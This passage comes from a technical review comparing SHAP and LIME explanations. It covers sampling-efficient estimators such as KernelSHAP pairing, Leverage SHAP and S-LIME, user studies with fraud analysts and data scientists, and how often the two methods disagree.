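Here s² is the surrogate's weighted squared error in a small trial run, π̄ is the average weight of a copy, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If s² is 0.05 and π̄ is 0.5, a margin of 0.05 requires about 615 copies and a margin of 0.025 requires about 2,460. For images of the digit 4, the strictest margins required between 200 and 20,000 additional copies, so any fixed default will use more copies than some images need and too few for others.

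Slack and colleagues checked the 95% ranges against estimates from 10,000 copies. The ranges contained those estimates 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. The new versions were also 53% more stable on average when the input changed slightly, although BayesSHAP showed no clear gain on German Credit. The method also queries the model on the copies where the surrogate's predictions are least certain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the surrogate's estimated error settled after a few hundred of these queries, compared with more than 1,000 when the copies were random.

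A narrow range means that more sampling would barely change the number. The kernel, background data or replacement values may still not suit the user's question, and a developer can build a model that misleads both LIME and SHAP.

In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) could not prove that KernelSHAP's estimates are unbiased, meaning correct on average over many runs, so they built an unbiased version. In their tests, the original's bias was negligible, and the unbiased version needed at least 20 times as many samples for the same accuracy. The original is less noisy because it fits a regression to the particular patterns it draws. If the model adds up its features' effects, that regression is exact for any sufficiently varied set of patterns, while the unbiased version still has sampling error.

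Covert and Lee also found that KernelSHAP needs fewer samples if it pairs each pattern it draws with the opposite one, in which every feature is switched. Each feature is then present in exactly half the samples. On four datasets, pairing reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, or about nine on average. SHAP's software already pairs most of the patterns it samples, so its users get much of this benefit by default.

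One suggested rule is to stop sampling when the largest standard deviation among the estimated SHAP values falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest values. Because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, an early estimate of it can be used to predict how many samples will be needed. Halving the chosen fraction requires four times as many samples.

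Newer estimators change how feature sets are sampled. Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter presented in 2025, draws every size of feature set equally often and corrects for this in the regression. With 20 features, about 11% of its draws fall on the 40 sets with exactly one feature present or one missing, compared with about 30% when sampling by the Shapley kernel. Musco and Witter prove that the number of model runs needed for a good approximation grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The leverage-enhanced Owen method of 2026 combines a similar idea with sampling at different values of t, the probability that each feature is present.

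Several variants of LIME are also meant to make its explanations more stable. S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang published in 2021, uses a statistical test to decide whether it has enough copies to choose the next feature, and draws more if it doesn't. GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling, so it mostly draws nearby copies rather than distant ones that would get almost no weight. This should help most when the kernel is narrow. DLIME avoids random copies by fitting the surrogate to similar cases from the training data.

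These repairs are hard to compare because researchers tested them on different data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists three medical datasets for DLIME and no tabular data for GLIME. A bank choosing between them would have to test each one on the bank's own model, using the same number of model runs, and measure the noise in the explanations.

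## Studies with people who use the explanations

There is no good evidence that either SHAP or LIME helps people more than the other. Two experiments gave professionals both methods, and neither found a significant difference in the quality of their decisions. How much an explanation helps people is separate from how faithful it is to the model, because people can misread an accurate explanation or be persuaded by a wrong one.

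### Dividing credit for a sickness score and a prize

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper reports two studies of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one study, 30 people learned the rule for the sickness score and divided a score of 2 between fever and cough. In the other, another 52 people read about three men who earn a dollar for every question that the best of them answers correctly. The first man gets five right, the second four and the third none, and the participants divided the resulting $5 among the men.

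In both cases, the most common answer matched SHAP. For the sickness score, that answer assigned 1 to each symptom. For the prize, it gave the three men $3, $2 and nothing. The first man adds $5 if he joins before the second and $1 if he joins after him, which averages $3. The second adds $4 if he joins before the first and nothing if he joins after him, which averages $2.

This suggests that Shapley values fit many people's sense of a fair division, but the evidence even for that is thin. Splitting the 2 points equally also gives each symptom 1. Dividing the $5 in proportion to correct answers gives $2.78, $2.22 and nothing, which round to the same whole-dollar amounts as SHAP's. The most common answer may also have come from a minority of the participants.

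The task doesn't test whether SHAP helps anyone understand a complex model. The participants already knew the whole rule, unlike a loan officer, who needs an explanation because they don't know how the model works. The participants also had to divide a total, which the Shapley value does and LIME's coefficients don't. Lundberg and Lee openly assume that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. If they had asked participants how the score would change without the fever, SHAP's +1 would have suggested a change in the wrong direction.

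### Predicting what a model will do

A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal ran such a test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) with 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The students worked with a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or with one that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

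In one version of Hase and Bansal's test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the other version, students saw a case and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output after some of the details changed, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so students couldn't do well by guessing the true answer.

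On the census data, students were correct about 71% of the time without explanations, and LIME raised this by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20. On the film reviews, LIME added only 1 point, with an interval of about −9 to +11. The gain on the census data was the only statistically significant one among ten combinations of method and dataset. If none of the methods had any effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 13%.

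One review shows how LIME can fail at this task. The model rated the review positive, but swapping three words made the prediction negative. LIME had given each of the five words it listed a weight below 0.04 and put 0.91 in the intercept, so a student had no reason to expect that changing those words would matter.

Hase and Bansal did not test SHAP, so their study can't show whether it is better than LIME. It does show that asking people for their opinion of an explanation is a poor substitute for measuring how well they perform with it. Students rated LIME's explanations highly for both census data (5.4 out of 7) and reviews (4.8), although LIME clearly helped with only one of them. Their ratings of individual explanations didn't reliably predict whether they would answer correctly.

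### Fraud analysts with LIME and TreeSHAP

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, compared SHAP and LIME in real fraud review. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed an online shop's payments that its model, a kind of random forest, had scored as neither clearly fraudulent nor clearly legitimate. They first saw only the transaction details, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models. Each listed six features in the same format, so the analysts couldn't tell the methods apart by their appearance.

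Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, its actual rate, instead of 50%. The analysts could pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300. In two extra conditions, the explanations listed random or irrelevant features.

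In the second study, Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy as the main measure with an estimate of the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions. Missing a fraud cost nearly four times as much as blocking an honest purchase of the same value. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved everything would be accurate about 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition.

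| Information shown | 2021: correct decisions | 2021: seconds per decision | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds per decision | 2022: analyst felt sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 9.5% | 79.2 | 12% |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 8.9% | 51.3 | 24% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 11.6% | 57.7 | 36% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 9.7% | 67.3 | 27% |
| With random features | – | – | 9.0% | 56.3 | – |

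In the 2021 study, TreeSHAP's lead over LIME in accuracy was about three transactions out of 300. Jesus and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller real difference. In the 2022 study, neither method significantly reduced the revenue lost compared with the score alone, and the difference between the two wasn't significant either. Explanations made of random features did about as well as real ones.

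TreeSHAP did make the analysts significantly slower than the score alone, but it was also the first explanation they saw, and they may have learned to ignore explanations later on. (The 2022 times seem to include a ten-minute penalty for each case passed to a senior colleague.)

The analysts' opinions changed more than their performance. In 2021 they rated LIME significantly lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster. Jesus and colleagues suspect that LIME's explanations were too repetitive, since one feature appeared in 90% of them. Across all the transactions, LIME used only 34 of the 111 features, while TreeSHAP used 89. Repetition doesn't help an analyst tell one transaction from the next, though it isn't necessarily a fault, because the model may rely on that feature.

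In 2022, the same analysts were most often confident in their decisions when they used LIME. Practice alone probably doesn't explain this, because their confidence fell again when they saw random and irrelevant features at the end. They could tell that those explanations were bad, but their decisions were no worse.

Both studies' main weakness is that they depend on the same three people and the same shop. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used simulated analysts to avoid relying on so few people. TreeSHAP's features matched those that analysts consider important in fraud cases slightly better than LIME's did (2.15 versus 2.05), but the confidence intervals overlapped. Even a clear lead on that measure wouldn't show that people catch more fraud with TreeSHAP.

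In an earlier study by Lundberg and others, five anaesthetists got better at judging the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's prediction and its SHAP explanation. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the study compared this with the doctors' unaided judgement, so the improvement may have come entirely from the prediction.

### Data scientists who trusted the plots too much

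Data scientists use explanations to find a model's mistakes before anyone relies on it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists look for faults planted in a census dataset and a model trained on it. Five used SHAP's plots, and six used plots from a generalised additive model, which is easy to read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

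For one fault, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, to imitate carelessly filled-in missing values. This made the predictions spike at that age, but only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. Ten realised, as they could have without a plot, that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today.

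Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious. This happened even when the researchers had deliberately made the explanations nonsensical, though less often among experienced participants. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available.

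That study had no group working without the tools, but a later one did. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, randomly assigned 119 machine-learning practitioners to work with or without explanation tools and asked them questions about a dataset and a model. Those who had static plots, from SHAP or an additive model, spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem. The researchers think that people stop looking once they see a plausible answer in a plot.

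These results are a reason to be cautious about SHAP's plots, but they don't favour LIME, which neither study tested. People could stop just as early when reading a bar chart of LIME coefficients.

### Few recent studies compare the two

Controlled studies that measure how well people perform with each method still seem to be rare in 2025 and 2026. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) covers both methods, but it tests whether a written explanation from a language model makes the plots easier to use. Across seven scenarios that included SHAP, LIME and heat maps of images, the added text raised people's ratings of their own understanding and trust by 0.35 and 0.26 points, respectively, on a five-point scale. The study doesn't establish that either method is better. Such ratings can rise without any improvement in performance, as they did among the fraud analysts.

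The wider literature is also inconclusive. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies, which found that explanations had inconsistent effects on trust, understanding and performance.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one said that the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They cared more about whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

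Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into scores. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Here Tₖ(A) is the set of k features with the largest absolute attributions in explanation A. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its attribution has the same sign in both explanations.

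Two correct explanations can have a low agreement score, as the bank's linear model shows. For the example applicant, LIME without binning gives 4 for income, 2 for savings and 1 for years in the job, while SHAP gives 0.4, −2 and 3. Savings is the only feature in both top twos, so feature agreement is 0.5. Its signs differ, so sign agreement is 0. Both explanations are correct because LIME gives slopes and SHAP gives differences from the average.

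LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs, where they used the same superpixels, with a feature agreement of 0.95, a sign agreement of 0.92 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Agreement was much lower for a neural network that sorted news articles by topic. KernelSHAP's word rankings typically had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 with those of other methods, while LIME's had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers had increased the number of samples until the attributions settled, so sampling noise probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement.

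On tabular data, the feature agreement score depends partly on how many features are available. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on criminal-justice data with only seven. Any two sets of five must then share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71. On fraud data with 111 features, Jesus and colleagues found that LIME and TreeSHAP shared 41% of their top six, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The two methods clearly picked out some of the same features, but an analyst who switched from one to the other would see three or four new ones in a typical explanation.

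*XALIGN* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME still sometimes give the same range of a feature's values different signs or sizes. It treats agreement among them as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Checking for agreement helps in deciding where to look more closely, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness because the methods share some weaknesses. For instance, KernelSHAP and LIME can both go wrong on unrealistic inputs.

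*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a more careful procedure. The user first checks that both methods explain the same output, such as a probability, and use the same features. The user then compares their background data and how they fill in absent features, and finally measures the sampling error in each. The remaining disagreement is evidence about the methods themselves only if all of these match.

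### How practitioners choose, and why SHAP is popular

Few practitioners seem to follow a procedure like this. Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of conflicting explanations from six methods. When KernelSHAP was one of the two, participants chose it 67% of the time, while they chose gradient times input 7% of the time.

A third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory, reputation or publication date rather than the explanation in front of them. In another third, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data. The exercise did not establish which explanation was more accurate, so the 67% measures only preference.

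Fourteen participants said they had run into such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as how easy a method was to use or how well its software was documented. Five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's figure of 86% for people without a principled approach therefore represents 12 of these 14 participants.

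SHAP's software also explains a good deal of its popularity. Kaur and colleagues chose SHAP partly because its package can plot a whole model as well as single predictions, whereas LIME explains only single predictions. They also mention SHAP's fast routine for tree models. Jesus and colleagues could use TreeSHAP with its default settings but had to adjust LIME because of its random sampling.

These are good reasons for a bank with a tree model to choose SHAP, particularly if it has to explain thousands of decisions, but they aren't evidence that SHAP describes a model more accurately or helps a loan officer make better decisions. SHAP's popularity can also lead more people to choose it. One of the participants who preferred SHAP to a gradient explained that it is more commonly used for tabular data.
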